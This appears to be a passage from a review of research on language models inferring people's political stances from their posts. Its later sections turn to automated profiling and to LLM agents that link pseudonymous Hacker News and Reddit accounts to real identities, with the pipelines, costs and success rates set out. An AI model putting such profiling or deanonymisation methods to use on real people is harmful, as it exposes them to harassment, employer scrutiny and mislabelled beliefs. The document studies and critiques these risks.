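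The researchers set aside 30% of each person's posts for testing and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise the rest. The summary covered the person's apparent political leaning, favourite subjects, tone, and whom they tended to praise or criticise. For each of 200 test posts, seven models then judged whether the author was on the left or the right, first from the post alone and then from the post and the summary together.

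Accuracy rose for every model, by 17.5 to 38.5 percentage points. xAI's Grok-2 gained the most, going from 35.5% to 74.0%. An older method based on who quoted whom had reached 68.5% on data from the same forum.

The gains from adding a summary are smaller than they look. Without one, no model scored above 42.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. This is probably because the models could answer "unknown", which always counted as wrong. A single forum post often gives no sign of its author's politics, so "unknown" was often the sensible answer, and part of the gain must come from models answering "unknown" less often. The best result is 24 points above a coin toss.

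The summary also stated the person's likely political leaning, so a model could copy that without using the post. Sucu and colleagues did not test models on the summaries alone, which would have shown how much the post added, so their result is best treated as evidence about user-level inference.

The method doesn't need many posts. Summaries based on ten posts chosen for their political vocabulary gave 66.2% accuracy, and those based on 50 gave 70.2%. Twenty posts chosen at random did just as well, at 70.6%, although Sucu and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than volume. Each figure comes from at most 250 test posts, so gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Some of the search words, such as "MAGA", are also newer than the forum posts, and even a random post on a politics forum is likely to be revealing.

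A model that works from a summary instead of retrieved posts never sees the originals, so it can't detect errors in the summary. Sucu and colleagues tried every pairing of the seven models, with one writing the summary and the other making the final judgement from it. Summaries by Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini generally led to lower accuracy, whichever model made the judgement. Someone checking a label in the Bluesky dataset can at least look at the posts it was based on.

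### When earlier messages help and when they mislead

A third option is to put some of the person's earlier messages in front of the one being judged. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, call such messages "human context". Language models normally learn to predict each word of a text from the words before it in the same text. Soni and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to use the author's earlier texts as well:

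$$\Pr(W_t \mid U_{1:t-1})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\left(w_{t,i}\mid w_{t,1:i-1},\,U_{1:t-1}\right)$$

Here $W_t$ is the person's latest text, $w_{t,i}$ is its $i$-th word, and $U_{1:t-1}$ is everything they wrote before it. The training data came from about 118,000 people's blogs, tweets, reviews and other writing.

Eight tasks tested whether this history helps models. Fine-tuning (adjusting a model on labelled examples of a task) with history improved predictions of the star ratings of four kinds of review and of an author's age. It also improved predictions of occupation, but only for the version that had the special training. History did not help with stance, where the ordinary Llama's F1 fell from 71.4 to 69.1 out of 100, a difference small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence against using history for stance, because at least half of the authors in the stance data had only one tweet.

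When Soni and colleagues included the history in the prompt to a Llama model without fine-tuning it, the model's score for classifying stance rose from 68.4 to 70.4. Its scores also rose for two kinds of review, but fell for two others and for classifying mood.

Their examples show why. A model misjudged one person's stance on atheism when given only a tweet about including family planning in foreign aid, which did not mention religion. It got the stance right when also given the person's earlier tweets, which complained about religious groups' influence on sex education. In another case, someone whose earlier reviews were mostly long complaints wrote an enthusiastic four-star review of a Chinese restaurant, and the model given those earlier reviews wrongly predicted one star.

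Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, found a similar pattern with four other models. Along with the tweet to be judged, they gave the models up to ten of the most similar tweets by the same person. Averaged over the models, macro F1 rose by 4.5 points on tweets about Covid measures in the United States, did not change on the SemEval tweets, and fell by 3.2 points on tweets about company mergers. This may be because Americans' views on masks and lockdowns were linked to party, while a person's view of a merger has little to do with what else they write. Adding a short description of the topic, written by another model, helped more reliably than adding the person's own tweets.

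The average for the SemEval tweets doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The extra tweets corrected 16% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and made another 12% wrong. Beck and colleagues concluded that a user's posting history can lead a model to classify a neutral tweet as expressing an opinion.

Relying on a person's posting history is less of a problem when the aim is to infer what they usually think. But a model that relies on it will misjudge someone who has just changed their mind about Trump, much as it would misjudge a harsh reviewer who finally enjoyed a meal.

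### Publishing stances of real accounts

Along with each label, Rostami and colleagues released a user identifier, the posts retrieved, the phrases the model relied on, its reasoning and its confidence. The wider dataset covers people's posting histories and records who liked or reposted whom. Other researchers can use this material to check the labels, but it also makes each entry a small political file on one person.

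Rostami and colleagues write that they gathered only the information the research needed. They don't specify what, if anything, they removed, or whether the user identifiers are real or substitutes. Substitutes would offer limited protection because the posts are public and their exact wording can identify the account. The ACL, the academic association that published the work, asks researchers in its ethics checklist to anonymise data and check it for sensitive information.

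In their ethics statement, they argue that the posts were already public and that they collected them through official channels. They also warn that the labels could contribute to profiling or "targeted harassment", and ask people to use the data responsibly and only for research. They don't explain how anyone would enforce this, or mention asking users for consent, telling them about their labels, or letting them object. The people most at risk are probably the 345 labelled as Trump supporters, because they are on a site where most of the others in the dataset oppose him. Perhaps half of those 345 were mislabelled and don't support Trump.

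There are good reasons to share such data. Researchers can't check each other's work without it, and platforms have made it harder to collect. Similar datasets also exist. Rostami and colleagues list two earlier Twitter datasets with about 300,000 machine-made labels each, and Ramaciotti Morales, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2024) published estimates of European social media users' positions on a left–right scale and attitudes to elites in *Attitudinally-positioned European sample dataset*.

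But other researchers have shared data with less exposure. For *Bluesky Social Dataset* (2025), which covers more than 4 million users, Failla and Rossetti removed usernames and post identifiers and made the times of posts less precise. People can ask by email to be removed, and the researchers promise to restrict access to earlier versions when they update the data. However, the dataset still includes the text of the posts, and people can only ask to be removed if they know it exists. Indiana University's *BlueSky Day 1 Archive* is not anonymised, but researchers have to apply for access.

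Beck and colleagues released only tweet identifiers and their labels, with no predictions about people. Anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from the platform, so they can't get tweets that have since been deleted. This makes research harder. When Beck and colleagues tried to fetch the tweets and author details for three older datasets, about four fifths were no longer available. A dataset that contains the text itself still has its copy of a post after the user deletes it from Bluesky.

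Some Bluesky users object even to datasets without political labels. In November 2024, the month Rostami and colleagues gathered their posts, an employee of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, released a million Bluesky posts with the users' identifiers. 404 Media reported that he withdrew them after complaints and apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*, some commentators defended the release, arguing that the posts were already public.

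Other people soon released similar collections. On the discussion page of one, a user asked for removal under Bluesky's developer guidelines but was told that they applied to apps, not datasets. In *Opt-out form?*, Hugging Face staff member clem suggested that the maker let people remove their posts. Sucu and colleagues likewise recommend an opt-out for anyone whose past posts a system uses to infer a political stance. In Europe, data protection law limits researchers' discretion, and Belgium's data protection authority has fined the research group EU DisinfoLab over published files that classified Twitter users by their politics.

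## Predicting positions on questions a person has not discussed

Rostami and colleagues could retrieve Bluesky users' posts about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but when someone has posted nothing about the target, a model has to rely on stance prediction. Two experiments with this method had very different results. In 2024, GPT-4o predicted Twitter users' stances on Trump about as well from tweets that never mentioned him as from tweets that did. In 2026, newer models tried to predict which position people would take in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, and were wrong more than 70% of the time.

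### Fifty tweets that never name the target

Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, studied 1,000 Twitter users who had tweeted in 2020 about three subjects: Trump, wearing masks against Covid, and racial equality after the death of George Floyd. They trained conventional classifiers on half of these users and tested every system on the other 500. GPT-4o read 50 tweets by each person, none of which contained the keywords or hashtags used to identify tweets about the three subjects. It then predicted whether the person supported or opposed each subject.

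Each score is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supporters and the share of opponents that a system classifies correctly. A system that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, whatever the ratio of supporters to opponents in the sample.

| Target | GPT-4o, all tweets together | GPT-4o, one vote per tweet | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.760 |
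| Racial equality | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.709 |
| Wearing masks | 0.680 | 0.674 | 0.599 |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of tweets. GPT-4o reached about its best accuracy with five tweets that named the target, but it needed 10 or 20 to reach the same level when the tweets didn't name the target.

Some tweets that didn't name the target were still political. In one that counted as not mentioning Trump, the user accused "the republicans" of opening "the biggest can of worms in history". Another was about putting Moroccan oil on wet hair. The dataset doesn't separate political tweets from non-political ones, so the experiment can't measure how well GPT-4o would do with the non-political tweets alone.

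GPT-4o also misread one side of each question much more often than the other, which the averages don't show. The published scores imply that it recognised about 95% of Trump's opponents but only about three quarters of his supporters. It recognised 96% of those who supported racial equality and 54% of those who opposed it, and 95% of mask supporters but only 41% of mask opponents. GPT-4o seems to have labelled people as mask supporters unless their tweets suggested otherwise. That was a sensible guess for Americans in general, 85% of whom said in a survey that summer that they regularly wore a mask in shops, but it worked poorly for these 500 people because supporters and opponents were almost equal in number.

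### Why reading the tweets together worked better

Almost all of the advantage of reading the tweets together came from predictions about Trump. When GPT-4o judged each tweet separately and the majority answer was used, it identified only about 45% of his supporters. The likely cause is that GPT-4o defaulted to "against" when a tweet gave no hint of a view. A similar default probably affected the majority votes on Reddit, where counting only the most confident answers helped.

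Loh and colleagues tried a different remedy, using the 500 training users to adjust the share of "support" votes a person needed before the system called them a supporter. This helped a lot for Trump but hardly at all for the other two targets, which suggests that the bias was specific to him. Having the model read all of a person's tweets at once still worked better. They attribute this to clear tweets helping the model interpret ambiguous ones. For example, "Four more years of this" could be a hope or a complaint, and another tweet showing which party the person dislikes can help the model tell which.

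The researchers could not tell whether extra tweets help because each adds a little information or because a larger sample is more likely to include one very revealing tweet. They also checked whether people on opposite sides used different moral vocabulary in their other tweets. The differences were small for racial equality (the strongest correlation was −0.16) and not significant for Trump or masks.

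### Labels made from hashtags

These users' labels come from a dataset in *Wearing Masks Implies Refuting Trump?* (2023), for which Zhang, Kwak and colleagues inferred people's positions from their tweets rather than asking them. They picked out the hashtags that expressed a side from the 50 most common on each subject, and labelled a tweet by whichever side had more hashtags in it. Only about 15% of tweets contained any hashtag, so they trained a language model on the labelled tweets, with the hashtags hidden, and used it to label the rest. A person counted as a supporter if at least 55% of their opinionated tweets on a subject were supportive, and as an opponent if 45% or less were.

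To check the method, Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 tweets about Trump by hand. Labelling by hashtag never confused support with opposition, but it missed 30 of the 45 tweets that expressed an opinion. The trained model missed fewer and classified 75 of the 100 tweets correctly. They did no such check for tweets about masks or racial equality.

Another of their tests suggests that the mask labels are the weakest. Among the most active users, retweets between people with the same label outnumbered retweets between people with different labels by 4.26 to 1 for Trump and 1.79 to 1 for racial equality, but by only 1.14 to 1 for masks. Either masks divided these users less or the labels were less accurate. Both would make stances on masks harder to predict, and GPT-4o's scores were also highest for Trump and lowest for masks.

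The labels also affect the comparison with tweets that name the target. If GPT-4o scored no higher than about 0.68 even when given people's tweets about masks, a lack of information can't be the main problem. Faulty labels or the model's assumptions are more likely causes.

### How much party alone would explain

All three subjects divided Americans by party, though not equally. In autumn 2020, Gallup found that 94% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's performance. Fox News reported a survey from that September in which 88% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans supported the Black Lives Matter movement. The gap on masks was far smaller. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans say they are regularly wearing masks in stores* (2020), 92% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans usually wore one.

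Suppose that a program knows each person's party and nothing else, and that the parties are equally large. It assumes that every Republican backs Trump and opposes the other two causes, and that every Democrat does the reverse. The surveys imply these balanced accuracies:

| Target | Party alone | GPT-4o with 50 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Racial equality | 0.86 | 0.75 |
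| Wearing masks | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The comparison is rough, because wearing a mask isn't the same as favouring masks and Twitter users aren't a national sample. GPT-4o also can't have followed exactly this rule, given how many people it classified as supporters of masks. But the order is the same, which suggests that much of its success came from inferring each person's political side and attributing that side's usual opinions to them.

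These opinions were closely linked in the dataset. Among people who supported both masks and racial equality, 6% backed Trump, compared with 71% of those who opposed both. A classifier given only these two stances predicted their stance on Trump with a macro F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o's scores on Trump average 0.86.

### Six positions instead of two

A harder test is to predict what someone will say in a specific argument. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, Stance-Bench, built from the public comments of 500 Hacker News users. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, identified the central question of each discussion and the positions people took on it, about six on average, and assigned the reference labels. The benchmark has 2,499 tasks across 414 discussions.

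For each task, a model receives the discussion, the list of positions and the person's eight most recent earlier discussions, including what they wrote and which position they took. The researchers removed comments by all 500 users from the discussion. The model predicts which position the person will take, given that they will comment. The person may have argued about the same subject in an earlier discussion, so some tasks may be easier than predicting a view on a new subject.

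The main results cover 781 tasks from 243 people. Given one attempt, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5%. Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a home computer, scored 26.9%. Picking one of six positions at random would be right about 17% of the time. Always choosing the most popular position in the discussion would be a better baseline, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on information about the person.

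### Finding the right answer and choosing it

A common way to improve a model's answers in mathematics or programming is to have it produce several and pick the best. When the task is to predict a person's position, this method fails if none of the candidate answers matches the person's actual position, or if a wrong candidate is picked even though a correct one is available. Coverage is the share of tasks in which the actual position is among the candidates, and the selection rate is the share of those tasks in which it is picked. Accuracy is the product of the two. The table compares two ways of getting four candidates. Some of its coverage figures were calculated by dividing the published accuracy by the selection rate, and some of its selection rates by dividing accuracy by coverage.

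| Model and method | Coverage | Right choice when covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, four separate attempts | 34% | 81% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, four varied answers | 73% | 35% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four separate attempts | 31% | 78% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four varied answers | 61% | 36% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, four separate attempts | 46% | 60% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, four varied answers | 71% | 29% | 20.6% |

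When separate attempts failed, they usually gave the same wrong answer. Gemini Flash gave only 1.29 different positions on average across its four attempts, and in about two thirds of tasks none of them matched the person's own. Taking the majority answer can't help in these cases.

When the researchers asked the models for varied answers instead, the right position was usually on the list, but the models were poor at identifying it. When it was on the list, Gemini Flash chose it 35% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of four at random.

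Training Qwen on other people's comments made it better at imitating comments but worse at predicting positions. The researchers trained it to write each person's actual comment followed by the position. After one pass through the data, its error in predicting the words of new comments fell from 4.35 to 2.51. However, the trained versions predicted the correct position 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the same model without this training. Some of the drop came from unusable answers, including some that were cut off before they reached a position.

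Zhao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding Qwen whenever it named the right position. Accuracy on a separate set of 283 tasks rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 rounds of training, but only to 25.4% in the next 150. The method compares eight answers to the same task and favours the better ones, so Qwen learns little about correctness when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. By the end, only about 40% of the groups of eight contained a difference to learn from.

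### Weighing each past comment

Zhao and colleagues then tried having the model process a person's past comments one at a time. The method starts with a direct score, $B_j$, for each position $j$, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that position given the discussion and the person's history.

A search then retrieves up to eight of the person's past comments that are similar to the discussion. For each comment $i$, the model estimates how likely the person is to hold each position, $p_i(j)$, and how likely the comment is to bear on the question at all, $w_i$. The evidence score is an average of the logarithms of these estimates, in which more relevant comments count for more:

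$$S_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i\log p_i(j)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Finally, the method adds the two scores, multiplied by two constants, $a$ and $b$, that the researchers fitted on other tasks, and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\,aB_j+bS_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,aB_k+bS_k}}$$

Suppose a discussion about office work has two positions, for and against compulsory attendance, and the model's direct score gives a 60% chance that a woman is in favour. One of her old comments, about commuting, has a relevance of 0.8 and suggests an 80% chance that she is against. Another, about desks, has a relevance of 0.2 and suggests a 60% chance that she is in favour. If both constants are 1, the combined probability that she is against is about 65%, so including her comments changes the prediction from for to against.

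The formula has a weakness when someone has written almost nothing relevant. Because it divides by the total relevance, eight comments with a relevance of 0.01 each have as much influence as eight with a relevance of 0.99, if they all lean the same way. So the method can give a confident answer about someone who has never discussed the subject.

With Qwen3-8B, the method had a macro F1 of 21.83 out of 100, compared with 19.27 for direct scoring. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 28.0%, or 17 more correct answers in 781 tasks. These F1 scores aren't comparable with those for two parties, because each position in each discussion is a separate class and many of the 497 classes contain only one or two people. Using the person's latest comments instead of the most similar ones worked about as well, with an F1 of 22.30.

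### Swapping in another person's history

This improvement could come from information about the person or just from the extra text. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved comments with another user's and changed nothing else. Macro F1 fell from 21.83 to 19.93 and accuracy from 28.0% to 25.7%, averaged over three replacements.

The drop suggests that the person's own comments helped, but it could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference in F1 (−0.17 to 3.90) includes zero. The swap was also partial, since the direct score still used the person's real history. The test therefore measures how much the extra step gained from the right person's comments, but not how much the whole prediction depended on that person.

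*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) had used a similar control on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its models predicted which reply had persuaded the person who wrote a post, and did worse when given another user's history.

Even a clear drop can be misleading, though, because another person's history differs in subject matter as well as in opinions. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a model that used a user's past articles to assign news articles to categories. Replacing the user's history with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. When the model was given only the categories of the past articles, the swap still produced 86% of that gap. When the researchers built substitute histories from other people's articles with the same categories and similar text,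 the gap shrank to 0.9 points.

Sorting news is a different task from predicting stances, so these percentages don't apply to Stance-Bench. A stricter swap on Stance-Bench would replace the person's comments with those of someone who writes about the same subjects but disagrees. If accuracy fell, the model would have to be using the person's opinions and not just their interests.

### Guessing from a group and knowing the individual

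The number of options explains only part of the difference between the two experiments' results. GPT-4o's score of 0.749 on racial equality is about halfway from guessing to a perfect score, while the best result on Stance-Bench, 28%, is only about an eighth of the way.

The difference in questions probably matters more. Someone who can tell that a person is a Democrat knows roughly what that person thinks of Trump, but party is little help in predicting positions in most arguments between programmers. Several of the six positions may also appeal to the same sort of person. The labels differ too, because the Twitter labels summarise many tweets by people who had taken a clear side, while a Hacker News label records the position a person took in a single discussion, which may have been a passing remark.

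Other research also suggests that language models predict the typical views of a group better than the views of a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict the same person's answers in new studies. Its accuracy, measured by how close the predictions came on each scale, was 0.748. With only 14 facts about the person, such as age, religion and party, accuracy was 0.746, and with no information about the person it was 0.734. The long questionnaire did help the model rank people relative to one another, but the correlation between its predictions and their real answers was still only 0.20, and lower on political questions.

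Models also exaggerate how much a group's members have in common. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real survey answers with those that models produced from demographic descriptions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

Evidence about a person can improve predictions if it concerns a closely related question. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Taiwanese election survey and ensured that each answer to be predicted had a related question among those the model saw. Always choosing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a classifier using only demographics was right 47.0%. Adding 28 of the person's other answers raised accuracy to 58.3%.

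The best language model, which was not trained on the survey, reached 52.1% using the same answers. On average, the language models were right 67% of the time about which party a person trusted most on welfare, but only 23% of the time about where the person stood between independence and unification with China. The trained classifier reached 56% on that question, so the answers contained information that the language models failed to use. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject.

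### What a wrong prediction means for the person

If a model predicts a person's opinions from those typical of their group, it will mostly be wrong about people who disagree with their own side. In the Twitter data, 29% of those who opposed both masks and racial equality did not support Trump, but anyone reasoning from the group would count them as his supporters. Reading more of their posts might only confirm which side they are on and make the wrong prediction seem more reliable.

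Running the model again is a poor check, since Gemini Flash usually repeated its wrong answers. A prediction is also harder for the person to rebut than a claim about what they said, because there is no post on the question to check. The model can still make its guess look documented by quoting the person's real posts on other subjects.

Zhao and colleagues warn against treating such predictions as verified beliefs or using them for consequential decisions about individuals. Even their best method predicted the wrong position in 562 of the 781 tasks.

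## Automated profiling and the re-identification of pseudonymous accounts

A guess about how a Reddit user votes does them little harm while nobody knows who they are. Many Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, which means they have a stable name with no public link to a real identity. But people whose posts reveal their attitudes often also mention their town, job or age. A few such details can be enough for re-identification, which means linking an account to a real person or to another of that person's accounts. Anyone who identifies the person can then attribute the account's opinions to them, including opinions that a model has only inferred.

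Researchers have mostly tested the steps of this process separately. Some measured how well language models collect personal details from posts, and others measured how often software can find the name behind an account.

### Eight attributes from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The comments came from forums where people were likely to mention their personal lives. The models had to infer each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location, but not their politics.

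GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 85.5% of the attributes right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). In an example the researchers invented to resemble the real comments, someone complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

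Two of the researchers had produced the reference labels by reading the profiles and using a search engine. This took them 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or 4 cents per profile compared with $4.30 for the researchers. Part of the time saving came from running eight requests at once.

None of the Reddit users confirmed the labels, so the 85.5% score measures agreement with two careful readers. It covers only the attributes those readers felt fairly sure about, an average of two per profile, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would make up answers for the other six.

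### Eighty-six attributes per user

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that records whatever personal information it finds rather than searching for a fixed list of attributes. It divides the work among four language model agents, whose roles are loosely based on how police profile offenders. One plans the next step, another collects posts, a third extracts personal details from them, and the fourth merges the new details into the profile and tries to resolve contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left.

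The researchers ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 Reddit users, chosen from the most active people in forums about personal matters. They had written an average of 857 posts and comments each over five months. The system produced an average of 86 attributes per user. Slightly more than half were sensitive, such as illnesses, debts and family troubles, and the rest could help identify the person, such as a workplace or a degree. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed a direct identifier such as a name or an email address.

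To check these results, two of the researchers judged a random sample of 1,000 attributes and counted an attribute as correct only if both agreed. Every attribute that AutoProfiler had given a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5 passed. However, they were checking the attributes only against the posts, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of the truth. They also point out that someone might talk about Seattle like a local without ever having lived there. A reader who saw only the posts would accept "lives in Seattle" as correct, and might also take a political view expressed as a joke to be sincere.

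The confidence scores are little help in finding such errors, because more than 98% of the attributes scored 4 or 5.

A smaller test on Twitter used better evidence. The researchers checked GPT-4's profiles of 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students against their homepages and professional pages. The attributes were right 88% of the time for the privacy researchers and 90% for the students. A homepage can confirm where someone studied, but it rarely shows whether they are in debt or how they vote.

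The speed and cost figures also come from the Twitter data. GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per user, while the researchers took about an hour per user, which they valued at $30. They therefore claim that AutoProfiler is 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than a human profiler. It would have cost more on the Reddit users, who had each written about 14 times as many words. The researchers did not hire professional profilers, so they estimated the human figure from their own work.

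### Narrowing a profile to a few people

Du and colleagues tried by hand to identify the people behind Reddit accounts, a step AutoProfiler does not perform. They took the ten users with the most identifying profiles and searched LinkedIn for people who matched. Each search left five candidates or fewer. For one user, only one candidate matched on location, occupation, education and gender, and that person's age and languages also fitted.

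Nobody confirmed that this candidate had written the posts. If the real author has no LinkedIn profile, a search can still return one plausible but wrong person.

Longer histories narrowed the search further. Users with fewer than 300 comments had 28 attributes on average, which left 88 candidates. Those with more than 800 comments had 99 attributes, which left ten. Each group had only five people, so the numbers are rough. Users who revealed the most sensitive information tended to give fewer identifying details, so some seemed to be protecting themselves.

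### Starting from a name

A stalker, or an employer checking an applicant, usually already knows the person's name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what software could find on the open web when given only a person's name and their employer or university.

The researchers began with 30 consenting people who had written computer science papers. Using models from Google and OpenAI, the software found 70 to 101 facts per person in 5 to 21 minutes. Three doctoral students doing the same task averaged 15 facts in 18 minutes. All of the students' facts were correct, compared with 79% to 93% of the software's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest model, cost less than $3 per person.

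In a second test, 30 volunteers from a wider range of occupations checked the facts the software had found about them. It found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and 92% were right. This is much firmer evidence than a comparison with posts, since the volunteers knew the answers.

The software was far less reliable about attitudes. In the first test, Chen and colleagues sorted the facts into 17 categories, and the one for personality, values and beliefs was the least accurate, at 52%. Accuracy in that category ranged from 21% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-4o. The researchers rejected any entry they couldn't verify, and a belief is harder to verify than a degree, so some of the rejected entries may have been true. Still, a profile can misstate someone's opinions even when it lists their jobs and prizes correctly, and the correct facts may make the opinions look more credible.

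### Harm from combined information

Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people, recruited mostly through universities, to imagine a stranger investigating them. The participants found it more invasive for the stranger to infer something from a text than to look it up, and most invasive for the stranger to piece it together from several sources. They rated the sensitivity of personality, values and beliefs at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, below health and finances (both 7.0) but above career history (4.3). They disagreed widely about whether systematically studying someone's public information is an invasion of privacy.

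The researchers analysed 2,159 comments on a Chinese social media post to find out what harm people had already experienced. The post's author had discovered that anyone could find her university, course and photograph by searching for her name. Commenters described harassment and anxiety, and worried about their reputations or about criminals tracking them. People who comment on such a post are likely to have had bad experiences, so the comments don't show how common the harm is.

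One of the 30 volunteers had posted about cafés and restaurants, with locations attached. The software used these posts to infer a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home, and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had contained this information. If a profile like this also included a political label, a hostile reader would know where to find the person and what they supposedly believed.

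### Naming Hacker News users

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that software could also search for the name behind a pseudonymous account. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised what each person had written. The researchers then had names, links, usernames and other direct identifiers removed from the summaries, and gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to look for next.

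The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The results on Reddit were weaker. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, which the researchers hid from it, and misidentified five. Of 36 people who had posted in a careers forum for software engineers, it identified nine and misidentified one. Lermen and colleagues think that many of these engineers' comments were too generic to distinguish the writers from others in the same job.

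The names of the agent's targets were already public, except for those of scientists whom the AI company Anthropic had interviewed about their work. Anthropic had published the interview transcripts with some details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had described their past research, and named 11. The researchers judged nine of these names to be right, but could not confirm them. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had earlier identified six scientists from 24 of the transcripts.

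### From a known person to a hidden account

Lermen and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, in which someone knows a person's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account. This may be the more worrying of the two for political opinions, because an employer could use it to find out what an employee says under another name.

The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, with direct identifiers removed from the accounts. A search program first picked out the accounts whose summaries most resembled a given LinkedIn profile. A language model then chose the most likely match or rejected all the candidates, and a second check gave the match a confidence score. The system answered only if the score was above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches but also the number of people found.

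The system found the correct account for 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. An older method found the correct account for 0.1% of them. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used that method in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and Lermen and colleagues adapted it to compare 332 fixed attributes, such as employers, schools and programming languages. The adapted version can use only those attributes, while a language model can use almost any detail in a comment. The search program alone reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model read and compare the candidates.

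The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% overstates how much has changed in practice. Before language models, anyone determined to find a particular account would have used a human investigator, and the researchers didn't test one. The 45.1% figure is also sensitive to a few errors, because 99% precision allows only four or five mistakes in about 450 answers. In a separate test with the same number of candidates and the same precision, the system found 33.0%.

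### Why known answers make the test easier

Researchers can check whether they have identified someone correctly only if they know the person's real name, so nearly all the people in these tests had revealed theirs somewhere. Somebody who links to their LinkedIn profile has little reason to hide their employer or city in their comments. The researchers later removed direct identifiers, but they left in employers, universities, places and even colleagues' names. Someone trying to stay anonymous would have tried not to mention these details, or might have changed them. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

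They partly avoided this problem by splitting one user's history in two and testing whether the system could match the halves. This test doesn't require real names, so it can include people who never revealed theirs.

In one such test, researchers split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from the largest film forum and one from five smaller ones. The system could use only what people had said about films. It matched the two sets for 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90% precision. At 90% precision, the match rate rose with the number of films a user had discussed in both sets, from 3% for one film to 48% for ten or more.

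Another test used comments on all subjects and split each user's history into older and newer comments, with a one-year gap between them. The system matched about a third of users at 99% precision, from 10,000 candidates. It kept comments that revealed opinions and values, so a person's attitudes could help link the two sets.

Even these tests are probably easier than linking two real accounts, because both halves of a split history were written under a single online identity. A person who opens a second account to discuss politics or an illness may deliberately avoid their usual subjects there.

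Lermen and colleagues argue that these biases inflate the number of people found but not the rate of wrong guesses, because a well-designed system should give no answer when a profile is vague. This is only partly convincing, because the agent's precision was 90% on Hacker News but 72% on the Reddit academics. The difference suggests that reliability can vary between groups, although the agent gave only 18 answers for the academics, too few to be sure.

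### The number of candidates

It is easier to pick one account out of a thousand than out of a million. Lermen and colleagues measured this by repeating the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. They fitted a line to these and three other pools, where $N$ is the number of candidates:

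$$\text{recall (\%)} \approx 98.35-8.88\,\log_{10}N$$

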